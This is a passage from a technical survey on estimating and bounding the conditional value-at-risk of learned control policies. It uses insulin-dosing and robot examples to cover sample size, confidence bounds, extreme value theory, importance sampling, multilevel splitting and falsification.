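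The choice of α can change whether a policy passes. The 90/10 policy has a CVaR of 100 at α = 0.1, 50 at α = 0.2 and 25 at α = 0.4, so an evaluator who looked at the worst 40% of episodes would find it just within budget. This could happen in practice because evaluators use different levels. Tetteh and Fleming use 0.1 but mention earlier work on similar robot tasks that reported CVaR at 0.5 and 0.25. Rockafellar and Uryasev give 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 as the usual levels in finance.

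People's own attitudes to risk do not identify a single value of α either. Gagne and Dayan reanalysed the choices of 792 people in a game with two successive decisions and uncertain rewards. A model based on CVaR fit the choices of 40% of them better than a model based on the mean, even after a penalty for its extra parameters, and many of those people behaved as if their α were below 0.2. The others showed no clear sign of caring about more than the average. The laboratory task offered only small rewards, so the result is weak evidence of what the same people would accept from a device that can put them in a coma.

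Tetteh and Fleming apply the same cost limit of 25 to the tail as to the mean, which keeps the comparison simple but makes the standard considerably stricter. When costs are never negative, CVaR at α = 0.1 can be up to ten times the mean, so a policy might need a mean as low as 2.5 to be sure of passing. Whether 25 is the right limit for the worst tenth is a medical question, because it depends on how 25 units of cost affect a patient.

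## Estimating a tail from a limited number of episodes

An evaluator doesn't know the true outcome distribution, so CVaR has to be estimated from a finite number of test episodes. The simple way is to run $n$ independent episodes, sort their costs and average the worst $\alpha n$. With 100 episodes and α = 0.1, as in Tetteh and Fleming's tests, the estimate is the average of only ten costs. If $\alpha n$ is not a whole number, the last episode included counts only in part. With 25 episodes and the same α, for example, the estimate is the two highest costs plus half of the third highest, divided by 2.5.

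*Estimating conditional tail expectation with actuarial applications in view* (Brazauskas, Jones and colleagues, 2008) proves that this estimate approaches the true CVaR as $n$ grows, if the mean cost is finite. The proof does not establish how many episodes are enough.

### The standard error

In a large sample, the estimate behaves like an ordinary average. The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula shows why. Near the best threshold, a small error in the threshold hardly changes the result, so the estimate is close to the sample mean of $\operatorname{VaR} + (C-\operatorname{VaR})^+/\alpha$. Working out the variance of that quantity gives

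$$\operatorname{Var}\big(\widehat{\operatorname{CVaR}}_\alpha\big) \approx \frac{\operatorname{Var}(C \mid \text{tail}) + (1-\alpha)\,(\operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha-\operatorname{VaR}_\alpha)^2}{n\alpha}.$$

Manistre and Hancock (2005), in *Variance of the CTE Estimator*, derived this formula for insurers, who call CVaR the conditional tail expectation. The variance within the tail is the usual term for an average of $n\alpha$ costs. The other term arises because the evaluator has to estimate VaR from the same episodes, and a sample that happens to have too many bad episodes puts the cutoff in the wrong place. Unlike the standard error of VaR itself, the formula doesn't require an estimate of the probability density at VaR. *Summary of “Variance of the CTE Estimator”* (2008), by the same two actuaries, warns that this density can be very hard to estimate in a tail.

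Suppose an episode's cost follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10, so that small costs are common and large ones increasingly rare. At α = 0.1, VaR is $10\ln 10 \approx 23$. Costs beyond any threshold exceed it by 10 on average, so CVaR is about 33, and the variance within the tail is 100, the same as for the whole distribution. The variance of the CVaR estimate is therefore

$$\frac{100 + 0.9\times 10^2}{0.1\,n} = \frac{1{,}900}{n},$$

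compared with $100/n$ for the mean. CVaR needs 19 times as many episodes for the same standard error. At α = 0.01 the factor is 199. With 100 episodes the standard error is 1 for the mean and 4.4 for CVaR at α = 0.1, so an approximate 95% interval runs from about 24.5 to 41.5.

These factors compare absolute errors, which is appropriate when both measures have to meet the same cost limit. The factors are smaller for relative error, because CVaR is larger than the mean. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the quantity being estimated takes 100 episodes for the mean, about 175 for CVaR at α = 0.1, and about 630 for CVaR at α = 0.01.

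CVaR is much harder to estimate when failures are rare and severe. The policy that costs 1,000 in 1% of episodes and otherwise nothing has a CVaR of 100 at α = 0.1. In 37% of evaluations with 100 episodes, no failure occurs and the estimate is 0. In another 37%, one failure occurs and the estimate happens to be right, and in the remaining 26%, the estimate is 200 or more. If the limit on CVaR were 25, more than a third of evaluations would pass this policy even though its CVaR is four times the limit.

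A better estimator cannot overcome this limitation in general. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (2026) analyses the task of choosing the option with the lowest CVaR from a finite list. It shows that the effective sample size is $n$ times the tail fraction, and that no method using only ordinary samples can improve on the resulting error rate by more than a constant factor. An evaluator who controls the simulator can do better by steering test runs towards failures.

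### Comparing and choosing policies

Most evaluations compare policies, and the difference between two estimates is less certain than either estimate alone. If two policies have the exponential cost above and the evaluator tests each on 100 separate episodes, the difference between their CVaR estimates has a standard error of 6.2, so a gap of 12 could easily be due to chance.

The evaluator can shrink this error by testing both policies on the same meals and the same sensor errors. Brazauskas and colleagues give the formula for paired data, with an insurance example in which two products depend on the same investment fund. If $\sigma_X^2/n$ and $\sigma_Y^2/n$ are the variances of the two estimates and $\sigma_{XY}/n$ is their covariance, the standard error of the difference is

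$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_X^2+\sigma_Y^2-2\sigma_{XY}}{n}}.$$

If the estimates have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error in the example falls from 6.2 to 2.8. This reduction depends on both policies doing badly in the same episodes. If one fails after late dinners and the other during exercise, pairing helps little.

When an evaluator picks the policy with the best (lowest) estimated CVaR from many, that estimate is likely to be too low. If ten policies all have a true CVaR of 33 and the evaluator tests each on 100 episodes, the lowest of the ten estimates will typically be about 26. The evaluator should therefore re-estimate the chosen policy's CVaR on new episodes before reporting it. The same applies when choosing among saved versions from one training run.

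### Why small samples mislead

Even for a single policy, the estimate is too low on average. The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula takes the minimum over thresholds, and the threshold that minimises the average in one sample slightly overfits that sample. For the exponential cost and 100 episodes, the expected estimate at α = 0.1 is 32.6 instead of 33.0, a bias of about a tenth of the standard error. Manistre and Hancock also say that, in their experience, the bias is usually much smaller than the sampling error. But *A Note on Nonparametric Estimation of the CTE* warns that the bias can be significant in small samples, and proves that no estimator can be unbiased for every continuous distribution.

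The bias is larger for the policy that costs 100 in exactly 10% of episodes. In a test of 100 episodes, the estimate is ten times the number of failures, capped at 100. It equals 100 in 55% of tests and is lower in the rest, averaging 88 overall. Because the estimate can miss only on the low side, a symmetric interval makes no sense here. In their theory, Bourigault and colleagues note that the normal approximation can fail in this case, where the probability of the worst outcomes adds up to exactly α.

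To avoid underestimating CVaR on average, the evaluator can fix a threshold $s$ from earlier runs, then average $s+(C-s)^+/\alpha$ over new episodes. This is an ordinary mean, and its expected value is never below CVaR. For the exponential cost, a threshold of 25 instead of the correct 23 raises the expected result only from 33.0 to 33.2. *Robust H2/H-infinity control under stochastic requirements* (2025), a paper on controller design, brackets the true value with two estimates. In each of several independent batches, it calculates the average at a fixed threshold, which tends to be too high, and the batch's own minimum, which tends to be too low. It then calculates a Student-t confidence interval for the mean gap between them.

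Standard confidence intervals for CVaR are often too narrow. Brazauskas and colleagues tested nominal 95% intervals on sets of 10,000 simulated samples from exponential, Pareto and lognormal distributions. For the worst 5%, the intervals that assumed no particular distribution contained the true value in only 52 to 61% of samples of size 20. This coverage rose to 76 to 85% with 100 observations and 82 to 89% with 250. For the worst 20%, coverage was 86 to 92% with 100 observations. Coverage seems to depend on how many observations fall in the tail, so a nominal 95% interval based on ten episodes probably contains the true value less than 95% of the time.

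Intervals that assumed the correct type of distribution did much better, with coverage of at least 89% in every case. An evaluator who knows that a cost is exponentially distributed can estimate its mean from all the episodes and calculate the tail from that mean. With 100 episodes and a mean of 10, this reduces the standard error of CVaR at α = 0.01 from about 14 to 5.6. But for a new policy nobody knows the type of distribution, and a wrong guess can produce a narrow interval that misses the true value.

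The *bootstrap* is another common method. The evaluator draws $n$ episodes at random from the $n$ in the test, allowing repeats, recalculates CVaR, and does this thousands of times to see how much the result varies. Each new sample can contain only costs that occurred in the test. If α is $1/n$, the CVaR estimate is the highest cost in the test, and about 63% of the bootstrap samples give the same value while none gives a higher one. If the test contained no failures, the bootstrap samples contain none either, so the interval can have both endpoints at 0 even for a policy that fails in 1% of episodes.

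When simulated episodes take little compute, the evaluator can check the standard error formula directly. They can repeat the whole evaluation, say, 50 times with new random settings, and compare the spread of the 50 estimates with the standard error the formula gives.

### Bounds for any sample size

Some confidence bounds hold for every $n$, not just large samples, but they require an assumption about the largest possible cost, $b$. If the cost is the number of readings below 70 mg/dL, $b$ is easy to find because a ten-day run has only 2,880 readings. A cost measured in money or injuries may have no natural limit.

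The method in Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, starts from a general result about samples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the sample's cumulative distribution is nowhere more than $\varepsilon$ above the true one, where $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. To get an upper bound, the evaluator takes a fraction ε of the episodes, starting from the cheapest, and pretends that each of them cost $b$. The CVaR of this worsened sample is the bound. When $\varepsilon<\alpha$, it equals

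$$\frac{\varepsilon\, b + (\alpha-\varepsilon)\,\widehat{\operatorname{CVaR}}_{\alpha-\varepsilon}}{\alpha}.$$

With 100 episodes and 95% confidence, ε is 0.122, which is larger than the worst tenth (α = 0.1), so the bound is $b$ regardless of the test results. The bound becomes informative at about 150 episodes for α = 0.1 and about 15,000 for α = 0.01.

An older bound, which Brown published in 2007, adds a margin to the estimate:

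$$\widehat{\operatorname{CVaR}}_\alpha + (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{5\ln(3/\delta)}{\alpha n}},$$

where $a$ is the lowest possible cost. It requires a continuous distribution, which rules out costs that are counts. Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound also works for counts and does not depend on $a$. Their paper claimed that it did not depend on $b$ either, but Thomas (2020), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*, corrected this. The correction matters to anyone using the bound for safety, because an evaluator who underestimates the largest possible cost gets a bound that is too low.

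The exponential cost with a cap of 1,000 has a true CVaR of 33. Typical 95% upper bounds from 1,000 episodes are 410 by Thomas and Learned-Miller's method and 485 by Brown's. With 100,000 episodes, they are 71 and 78. Some of the gap between these bounds and the true CVaR is unavoidable. A failure that costs 1,000 and occurs in 0.3% of episodes would raise CVaR from 33 to 62, but it has a 5% chance of never appearing in 1,000 episodes, so a valid method cannot routinely rule it out. The rest of the gap comes from allowing for errors everywhere in the distribution at once, including parts that hardly affect CVaR.

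Later work extends the approach of worsening a distribution and calculating its CVaR. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) shows that Thomas and Learned-Miller's bounds are a special case of a method that bounds one distribution's CVaR using samples from another. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) uses such bounds to evaluate policies that observe only part of their environment.

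The same reasoning applies to simulator errors. If a simulator's cumulative probabilities could be off by two percentage points, the evaluator would have to assign the maximum cost to a fifth of the worst tenth of episodes. With a maximum of 1,000, this alone adds 200 to the bound. Only data from outside the simulator can show that the error is no larger than two points.

If costs have no upper limit, bounding the estimate's error requires another assumption about their distribution. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) assumes that very large costs become rare quickly, roughly as in a normal or exponential distribution. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) also covers heavier tails by truncating extreme values and assuming a condition on the distribution's moments. An evaluator cannot verify either assumption from the few tail episodes used for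 the estimate.

### No failures so far

Many evaluations end without a catastrophic failure. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ episodes without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper confidence limit of $p\approx 3/n$, known as the *rule of three*. With no failures, 1,000 episodes rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, and 100 episodes rule out only those above about 3%. If one failure occurs in the 1,000, the limit rises to about 0.47%.

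A test run with no catastrophic failures can be misleading. Fox and colleagues saw none in their first five test seeds, a total of 450 episodes, but by the rule of three that result excludes only failure rates above 0.67%. If the episodes were independent, a policy with the eventual failure rate of 0.22% would have had a 37% chance of completing all 450 without a catastrophic failure. Ruling out even the 0.07% rate they reached with stricter selection would take about 4,300 episodes with no such failures.

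The rule of three bounds how often failures happen, but not how severe they are. After 1,000 episodes without a failure, failures with a loss of 1,000 each could still add about 30 to CVaR at α = 0.1.

### The worst observed outcome

Researchers sometimes report the worst result they saw, which depends heavily on how many episodes they ran. A test of $n$ episodes has a $1-0.99^n$ chance of including at least one from the worst 1%, which is 10% for ten episodes and 63% for 100. The table gives expected results for the exponential cost with a mean of 10, whose true CVaR at α = 0.1 is 33.0.

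| Episodes | Chance of including one from the worst 1% | Expected worst observed cost | Expected CVaR estimate, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 29 | 29 |
| 100 | 63% | 52 | 32.6 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 75 | 33.0 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 98 | 33.0 |

A team that runs more episodes will tend to report a worse maximum for the same policy. Two maxima are comparable only if they come from the same number of episodes. If one team ran 1,000 episodes and another ran 100, the first team can draw random subsets of 100 from its results and report the average of their maxima. The worst episode is still worth examining, because its record may show how the policy failed.

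### Extrapolating beyond the data

With 1,000 episodes, the worst 0.1% consists of one episode. *Extreme value theory* offers a way to estimate such a tail from the shape of the less extreme part. For a wide class of distributions, the excess over a high threshold $u$ approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

$$P(C-u>y \mid C>u) \approx \Big(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\xi}.$$

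Here $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the shape. When ξ is negative, costs have an upper limit. When it is 0, the tail is exponential, and when it is positive, very large costs are much more common. The evaluator chooses $u$, fits σ and ξ to the excesses, and then calculates VaR and CVaR for levels beyond the data. If a fraction $p_u$ of episodes exceeds $u$, and ξ is below 1 but not 0, the results are

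$$\operatorname{VaR}_\alpha = u+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\Big[\Big(\frac{p_u}{\alpha}\Big)^{\xi}-1\Big], \qquad \operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{\operatorname{VaR}_\alpha+\sigma-\xi u}{1-\xi}.$$

If we use the worst 100 of 1,000 episodes for the exponential cost, $u$ is about 23 and σ is 10. The correct shape is ξ = 0, which gives a CVaR of 79 for the worst 0.1%. But with 100 excesses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so we cannot distinguish ξ = −0.2 from ξ = 0.2. With σ held at 10, those two shapes give CVaRs of 56 and 130. Both may appear to fit equally well because nearly all the data lie well below the worst 0.1%.

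The choice of threshold adds to the uncertainty. A low threshold includes ordinary episodes whose distribution is a poor guide to the extremes, while a high one leaves too few excesses to fit. If ξ is 1 or more, CVaR is infinite. If ξ is between 0.5 and 1, CVaR is finite but the variance is infinite, so the standard-error formula fails. *Estimating the Conditional Tail Expectation in the Case of Heavy-Tailed Losses* (Necir, Rassoul and Zitikis, 2010) proposes an estimator for that range. A cost that counts time steps has a maximum and so a finite variance, but a fit with positive ξ can predict costs above that maximum.

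The main weakness of extrapolating from a learned policy's moderately bad episodes is that the worst failures may have a different cause. Most of an insulin policy's bad episodes might come from large late meals, while a rare disaster comes from a sensor that sticks at a high reading and makes the policy dose repeatedly. A curve fitted to the late-meal episodes contains no information about the stuck sensor. Extrapolation is more reasonable if the evaluator has read the records of the worst episodes and found that they look like more severe versions of the milder ones.

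### Episodes that share a patient or a training run

All these calculations assume independent episodes. A hundred episodes from one virtual patient are not independent evidence about patients in general, since they share the same insulin sensitivity and the same trained policy. Suppose there are $m$ episodes for each of $k$ patients, and ρ is the correlation between two episodes of the same patient. For a mean, the effective number of independent episodes is

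$$\frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

The formula also works for CVaR in large samples if ρ is calculated from the transformed cost $(C-\operatorname{VaR})^+$. With 30 patients, 100 episodes each and ρ = 0.2, the 3,000 episodes give about as much information as 144 independent ones. Running more episodes with the same 30 patients could not raise this number above 150.

To get an interval that reflects this, the evaluator can resample whole patients. Each round draws 30 patients at random from the 30, allowing repeats, then pools all their episodes and calculates CVaR. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. Drawing individual episodes instead would treat the 3,000 as independent and make the interval far too narrow.

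What to resample depends on the question. The program should keep all 30 patients and resample episodes within each if the conclusion is only about those patients. It should resample patients if the conclusion is about new ones. A company that will ship one finished policy can treat that policy as fixed, but a claim about the training algorithm must also account for differences between training runs. For such a claim, the program can draw patients first, then draw from each selected patient's training runs.

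Resampling is unreliable when there are few clusters. Resampling three training runs can produce only ten different combinations, and one resample in nine consists of the same run drawn three times. Reporting the three results separately is more honest. The rule of three also applies to clusters. If none of 30 patients has a failure, the share of patients prone to failure could still be as high as about 10%, however many episodes each patient contributed.

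Evaluators also have to decide whether to calculate CVaR for each training run and average the results, or to pool the episodes from all runs first. Tetteh and Fleming average over the one to four runs available. Suppose two runs yield policies that never incur a cost, and a third yields a policy that incurs a cost of 100 in 30% of episodes. At α = 0.1, the separate CVaRs are 0, 0 and 100, which average 33. Pooling the episodes gives a CVaR of 100, because a tenth of all episodes have that cost. The average describes the tail of a typical trained policy, while the pooled figure describes the worst tenth of episodes for someone who doesn't know which policy they will get. When the runs have equal numbers of episodes, the pooled figure is never lower than the average.

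### Data that change over time

Episodes in a sequence can also depend on one another, as when a patient's bad week affects the next. *Robust Nonparametric Methods for α-Mixing Sequences via Median-of-Means* (2026) gives a CVaR bound for sequences in which this dependence fades with time (the α in the title is unrelated to the tail level). The method divides the sequence into blocks, averages within each block and takes the median across blocks, so a few corrupted blocks have little effect on the estimate. It does not solve the problem of episodes that share a patient, because the patient's insulin sensitivity may persist throughout the test and keep the dependence from fading.

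Conditions can also drift, for instance when a patient changes jobs or a manufacturer changes the sensor, and then there is no single distribution to estimate. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that instead adjusts the system as results arrive. The method has one control setting, such as how strictly a filter rejects a language model's answers. After each round it calculates $s+(C-s)^+/\alpha$ from the latest loss $C$, tightens the setting if the result is above the target and loosens it otherwise. It also updates the threshold $s$ from past losses.

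Chen and colleagues prove that, after $T$ rounds, the CVaR of the losses that occurred exceeds the target by at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{T}$, even if an adversary chooses the conditions. Comparable methods for a mean achieve $1/T$. In tests on toxic language-model output and on a portfolio of shares and bonds from 1991 to 2025, the method kept the average over the worst 15% close to the target. Fixed settings chosen from the first 1,000 observations were mostly too cautious.

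Because the proven constant is large, the paper's inequalities guarantee a gap of less than a tenth of the possible range of losses for the worst 10% only after about 100,000 rounds, although the experiments settled much sooner. The guarantee also covers a system that keeps changing its setting, so it is not a confidence interval for a fixed policy. It assumes that the strictest setting brings the loss down to its minimum. A language model can meet this assumption by declining to answer, which produces no toxic text, but an insulin pump has no setting that reliably prevents both high and low glucose.

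## Testing aimed at rare failures

Ordinary test episodes are inefficient for studying rare failures because almost all of the episodes end well. An evaluator with a simulator can choose the conditions instead, for example by making large late dinners or sensor faults much more common than they are in daily life. The evaluator may want to estimate how probable or severe failures are, or just to find one so that engineers can fix it. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats these as separate tasks and adds a third, finding the most likely failure. An evaluator who needs an estimate cannot stop at the first failure, because the estimate has to account for all of them.

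In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling, using almost 300,000 episodes for each. The median policy still fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A search that used a learned guide to difficult starting positions needed 33 episodes on average to find a fall, about 3,100 times fewer than random testing. Using the same guide to estimate the rate of falls gave a smaller saving. An estimate within a factor of three, with 95% reliability, took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000, or 34 times fewer.

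### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* estimates a failure rate from episodes in which hard conditions are too common. The evaluator first states how often each condition $x$ occurs in ordinary use, $P(x)$, then chooses a test distribution $Q(x)$ that favours the hard ones. Each episode gets a weight that undoes the extra sampling. If $F_i$ is 1 when episode $i$ fails and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $n$ episodes is

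$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i F_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)} .$$

The estimate is correct on average as long as $Q$ gives some chance to every condition that can cause a failure.

Suppose that the earlier policy, which has a cost of 1,000 in 1% of episodes and zero in the rest, fails only after large late dinners. These occur in 2% of episodes, half of which end in failure. The evaluator runs 100 episodes and puts a late dinner in about 50 of them. Each late-dinner episode then has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and each other episode has a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. About 25 episodes fail, so the estimated failure rate is 25 × 0.04/100 = 1%. Its standard error is 0.17 percentage points, compared with 1 point for 100 ordinary episodes. Ordinary testing would need about 3,300 episodes to match it.

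The same weights work for CVaR. The evaluator puts them into the threshold formula:

$$\widehat{\operatorname{CVaR}}_\alpha = \min_{s}\Big\{ s+\frac{1}{n\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(C_i-s)^+\Big\}.$$

In the example, the estimate at α = 0.1 is 100, with a standard error of 17. The same number of ordinary episodes gives a standard error of about 100.

This works because the evaluator was right about what causes the failures. Suppose instead that the policy also fails in 0.5% of episodes without a late dinner, so the true failure rate is 1.49%. A confident evaluator puts late dinners in 99% of the test episodes, and each episode without one then gets a weight of 98. In 99.5% of such tests, the policy fails in none of these episodes, and the estimate is about 1% with an apparent standard error of 0.1 points. In the other 0.5%, a single failure raises the estimate by 98 percentage points. The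 method is still correct on average, but almost every evaluator would report a rate that is too low and a margin of error that excludes the true rate.

Two checks on the weights help. Their average should be close to 1, because $Q$ only redistributes the episodes. The *effective sample size*,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

is low when a few episodes carry most of the weight. If the confident evaluator's 100 episodes include one without a late dinner, the effective sample size is 1.04. If they include none, all weights are equal and the effective sample size is a reassuring 100, but the average weight is only 0.02. Neither check can detect a failure that the simulator never produces.

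Evaluators can also limit the weights in advance by drawing a fixed fraction λ of episodes from the ordinary distribution, so that no weight can exceed 1/λ. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), a paper on language models that rarely make mistakes, uses this *defensive* mixture with the cross-entropy method. That method runs a batch of tests, shifts $Q$ towards the conditions that produced failures, and repeats, so it needs some failures to start with.

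Uesato and colleagues had too few failures from the finished policy to learn from, so they used weaker policies. Earlier versions from the same training run failed more often, and the researchers trained a network on those episodes to predict the chance of failure, $f(x)$, from the starting position $x$. They prove that when chance also affects the outcome, the test distribution that gives the lowest-variance estimate of the failure rate is proportional to $P(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $P(x)$ is the probability of starting at $x$ in ordinary testing. If one position is 100 times as likely as another to lead to failure, its sampling rate relative to $P(x)$ should therefore be ten times as high. The approach assumes that the finished policy fails in ways that resemble its earlier failures. In case it doesn't, they suggest running ordinary tests in parallel and using those results if several failures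 turn up, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

Long episodes cause another difficulty because, if the evaluator changes the probabilities at every step, the episode's weight is the product of all the step weights. The same multiplication causes trouble when evaluators reweight records of past treatment. If the step weights are independent, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance of their product is about 0.5 after 40 steps and about 3 trillion after the 2,880 steps of a ten-day insulin episode. Someone testing an insulin policy should therefore change the probabilities of a few things, such as the size of each day's dinner, and keep the original probabilities for the noise in every sensor reading.

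He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, used importance sampling on a simulated four-legged robot in episodes of up to 40 steps. The original policy failed about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs, so 100 failures would have taken some 280,000 ordinary runs. They used about 120,000 reweighted ones. They also ran 50 trials on a physical robot putting a banana on a plate. The effective sample size was 12.4, and the estimated failure rate of the original policy was 11%, with a 95% interval from 6 to 17%. Fifty ordinary trials at that rate would give an interval of about plus or minus 9 percentage points, so the weighting narrowed the interval roughly as much as tripling the number of trials would have. That gain is useful on real hardware but far short of the gains in simulation.

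In the improved policy, the learned model that chose the test conditions also decided when a specialist policy should take over. If the model wrongly rates a situation as safe, the specialist does not take over and the evaluator runs few tests of that situation.

Newer work extends these methods to much rarer events. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate how often a language model produces a given rare output. They alter the model's weights until the output becomes common, then correct for the change. They test this on events as rare as one in a billion and compare the results with independent estimates. *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) keeps the ordinary test distribution and uses a learned classifier to reduce noise in the estimate. The method averages the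 difference between the actual and predicted outcomes over the test episodes, then adds the mean prediction, which takes little compute to calculate even over a huge number of conditions. A poor classifier makes this estimate noisier but does not bias it.

### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* needs no advance guess about which conditions are hard. It needs a score that shows how close each episode came to failure, such as the lowest glucose reached. The evaluator breaks the small probability of failure into a chain of larger ones. With levels $L_1 > L_2 > \dots > L_K$, where $L_K$ is the failure threshold, and with $L_0$ set at infinity,

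$$P(\text{score}<L_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P(\text{score}<L_k \mid \text{score}<L_{k-1}).$$

Suppose the evaluator runs 1,000 episodes and keeps the 500 with the lowest glucose. The cutoff, perhaps 68 mg/dL, becomes the first level. The program copies the kept episodes until there are 1,000 again, then makes small random changes to the meals and sensor errors in the copies. It rejects any change after which glucose no longer drops below 68. It accepts each remaining change with a probability chosen to keep meals and errors as common as they would naturally be among episodes below 68. Then it keeps the lowest half again to set the next level, and repeats the process. If the failure threshold is the 13th level, the estimated failure rate is $0.5^{13}$, or about 1 in 8,200.

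In *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024), the program instead copies an episode up to the moment it first crosses the level, then simulates the rest again with new random events. For an insulin policy, this would mean restarting from the first reading below 68 and simulating the rest of the evening again.

Splitting's advantage over ordinary testing grows as failures become rarer. Relative to the square of the failure rate $p$, the variance grows in proportion to $1/p$ for ordinary testing but only roughly in proportion to $\log(1/p)$ for splitting. If the failure rate drops from one in a thousand to one in a million, ordinary testing needs a thousand times as many episodes to keep the same relative precision, while splitting needs about twice as many.

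In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) applied splitting to OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system. They simulated ten-second stretches of motorway driving with five other vehicles, varying the weather, the starting positions and the other drivers' behaviour. The score was the shortest time to collision, and anything below 0.1 seconds counted as a failure, whether or not the cars touched. Failures occurred in about 1 in 10,000 simulations, or once per 1,250 miles. Splitting reduced the variance of the estimate by up to a factor of ten compared with the same number of ordinary simulations, but ordinary sampling did better for events more common than about one in a thousand.

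The rate of one per 1,250 miles applies to the simulated traffic, and Norden and colleagues state that no search algorithm can correct for an unrealistic simulator. Their test car also had no radar, which most cars with OpenPilot use, so the real system might have avoided some of these crashes.

Splitting can also miss a whole kind of failure. If a stuck sensor causes a sudden crash in glucose after two normal days, the episodes that were about to develop the fault look safe, and the program discards them at the first level. Norden and colleagues say that the number of samples and the way the program varies the copies both limit which failures it discovers. Repeating the procedure from new starting episodes is a partial check, since very different answers would suggest that some runs missed an important group of failures.

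### Tail-Influence Sampling

Importance sampling usually runs complete episodes, and much of each one may be uninformative. *Tail-Influence Sampling*, which Bourigault and colleagues published in September 2026, instead lets the evaluator start in any state, take one action and see what happens next. The policy stays fixed, and the problem is how to divide a budget of these single-step queries among state-action pairs to estimate CVaR as accurately as possible.

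The method starts with a pilot. The program queries every pair equally often and fits a provisional model of the rewards and next states. Working backwards from the end of an episode, it calculates the distribution of returns and finds VaR. It then goes through the pilot results and calculates how much each observed outcome would move the estimate of CVaR, adding up the effects of every point in an episode at which the pair can occur. The standard deviation of these effects is the pair's *tail influence*, $\sigma_g$. If a pair $g$ gets a share $b_g$ of the total budget $N$, the mean squared error is approximately

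$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_g \frac{\sigma_g^2}{b_g}, \qquad \text{which is lowest at}\quad b_g=\frac{\sigma_g}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

The program spreads a small part of the remaining budget evenly and divides the rest in these proportions. It discards the pilot data and calculates CVaR from the new queries.

An example from the paper shows why visit counts or reward variance would not work in place of tail influence for dividing the query budget. A policy chooses equally often among ten actions. One action returns 0 with probability 0.1 and 5/9 otherwise. Each of the others returns 1/3 or 2/3 with equal probability. All ten have the same mean and variance. But VaR at α = 0.1 is 1/3, and only the first action can return less than that. The other nine have no tail influence, so nearly the whole budget should go to the first. In theory, this reduces the squared error to 10% of what an even split gives.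 With 400 queries per action, including the pilot, the method reduced it to 16%.

The main test used CliffWalking, a standard grid of 4 by 12 squares on which a walker has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. The ground is slippery, so each step goes in the intended direction only a third of the time and sideways otherwise. The policy under test walks right beside the edge. The budget was 400 queries for each of the 149 pairs. At α = 0.1, Tail-Influence Sampling had a squared error 41% lower than *learned occupancy*, which divides the budget according to how often the pilot model predicts a visit to each pair. Its squared error was 76% lower than that of complete episodes using the same number of steps. On a scale where each fall loses 1 point, the typical error was about 0.04 with Tail-Influence Sampling and 0.09 with complete episodes. Compared with a version that aimed at the mean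 return instead of the tail, its squared error was only 18% lower. Much of the advantage over complete episodes therefore probably comes from querying single steps and reusing the results for each pair throughout the episode.

A short pilot can miss a rare outcome. If an action leads to a fall in 1% of cases, 40 pilot queries will miss the fall about two times in three. The pair then looks predictable and gets hardly any further queries, although it may be the source of the worst episodes. As a safeguard, Bourigault and colleagues average the tail-based shares with the learned-occupancy shares. Every pair gets at least half of what either rule would give it, so in theory the variance is at most twice that of the better rule. On CliffWalking, this *anchored* version's squared error was 16% higher than the plain version's but 32% lower than learned occupancy's. In a test on language models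 that repeatedly revise their answers, the plain version did worse than an even split for two of six models, while the anchored version reduced the error to between 6 and 9% of the even split's for all six. The safeguard fails if the pilot underestimates both how influential a pair is and how often the policy reaches it.

The method also loses its advantage when all actions have equal influence on the tail. In the ten-action example, its squared error was then more than four times that of an even split. It has no advantage either when failures are so rare that CVaR only repeats the mean, because the simpler score for the mean then divides the budget the same way. In tests on financial questions, where failures were this rare, a mixture based on the mean did better than the anchored version in 15 of 16 settings.

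All of this requires restarting in any chosen state, which is possible in an insulin simulator but not with a real patient. The theory also assumes a fixed, finite list of states. The state has to include everything that affects the next dose, and for Fox and colleagues' policy that includes four hours of readings and doses, which have too many combinations to list in a table. The evaluator would have to group similar states, which would add an error that the theory does not cover.

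### Searching for any failure

*Falsification* is the search for any conditions that make a policy fail. The evaluator states which conditions are allowed, as for a worst-case bound, but does not need to know how likely they are. An optimisation program then searches for the meals that produce the lowest glucose by running an episode, changing the meals, and keeping the changes that lower glucose further.

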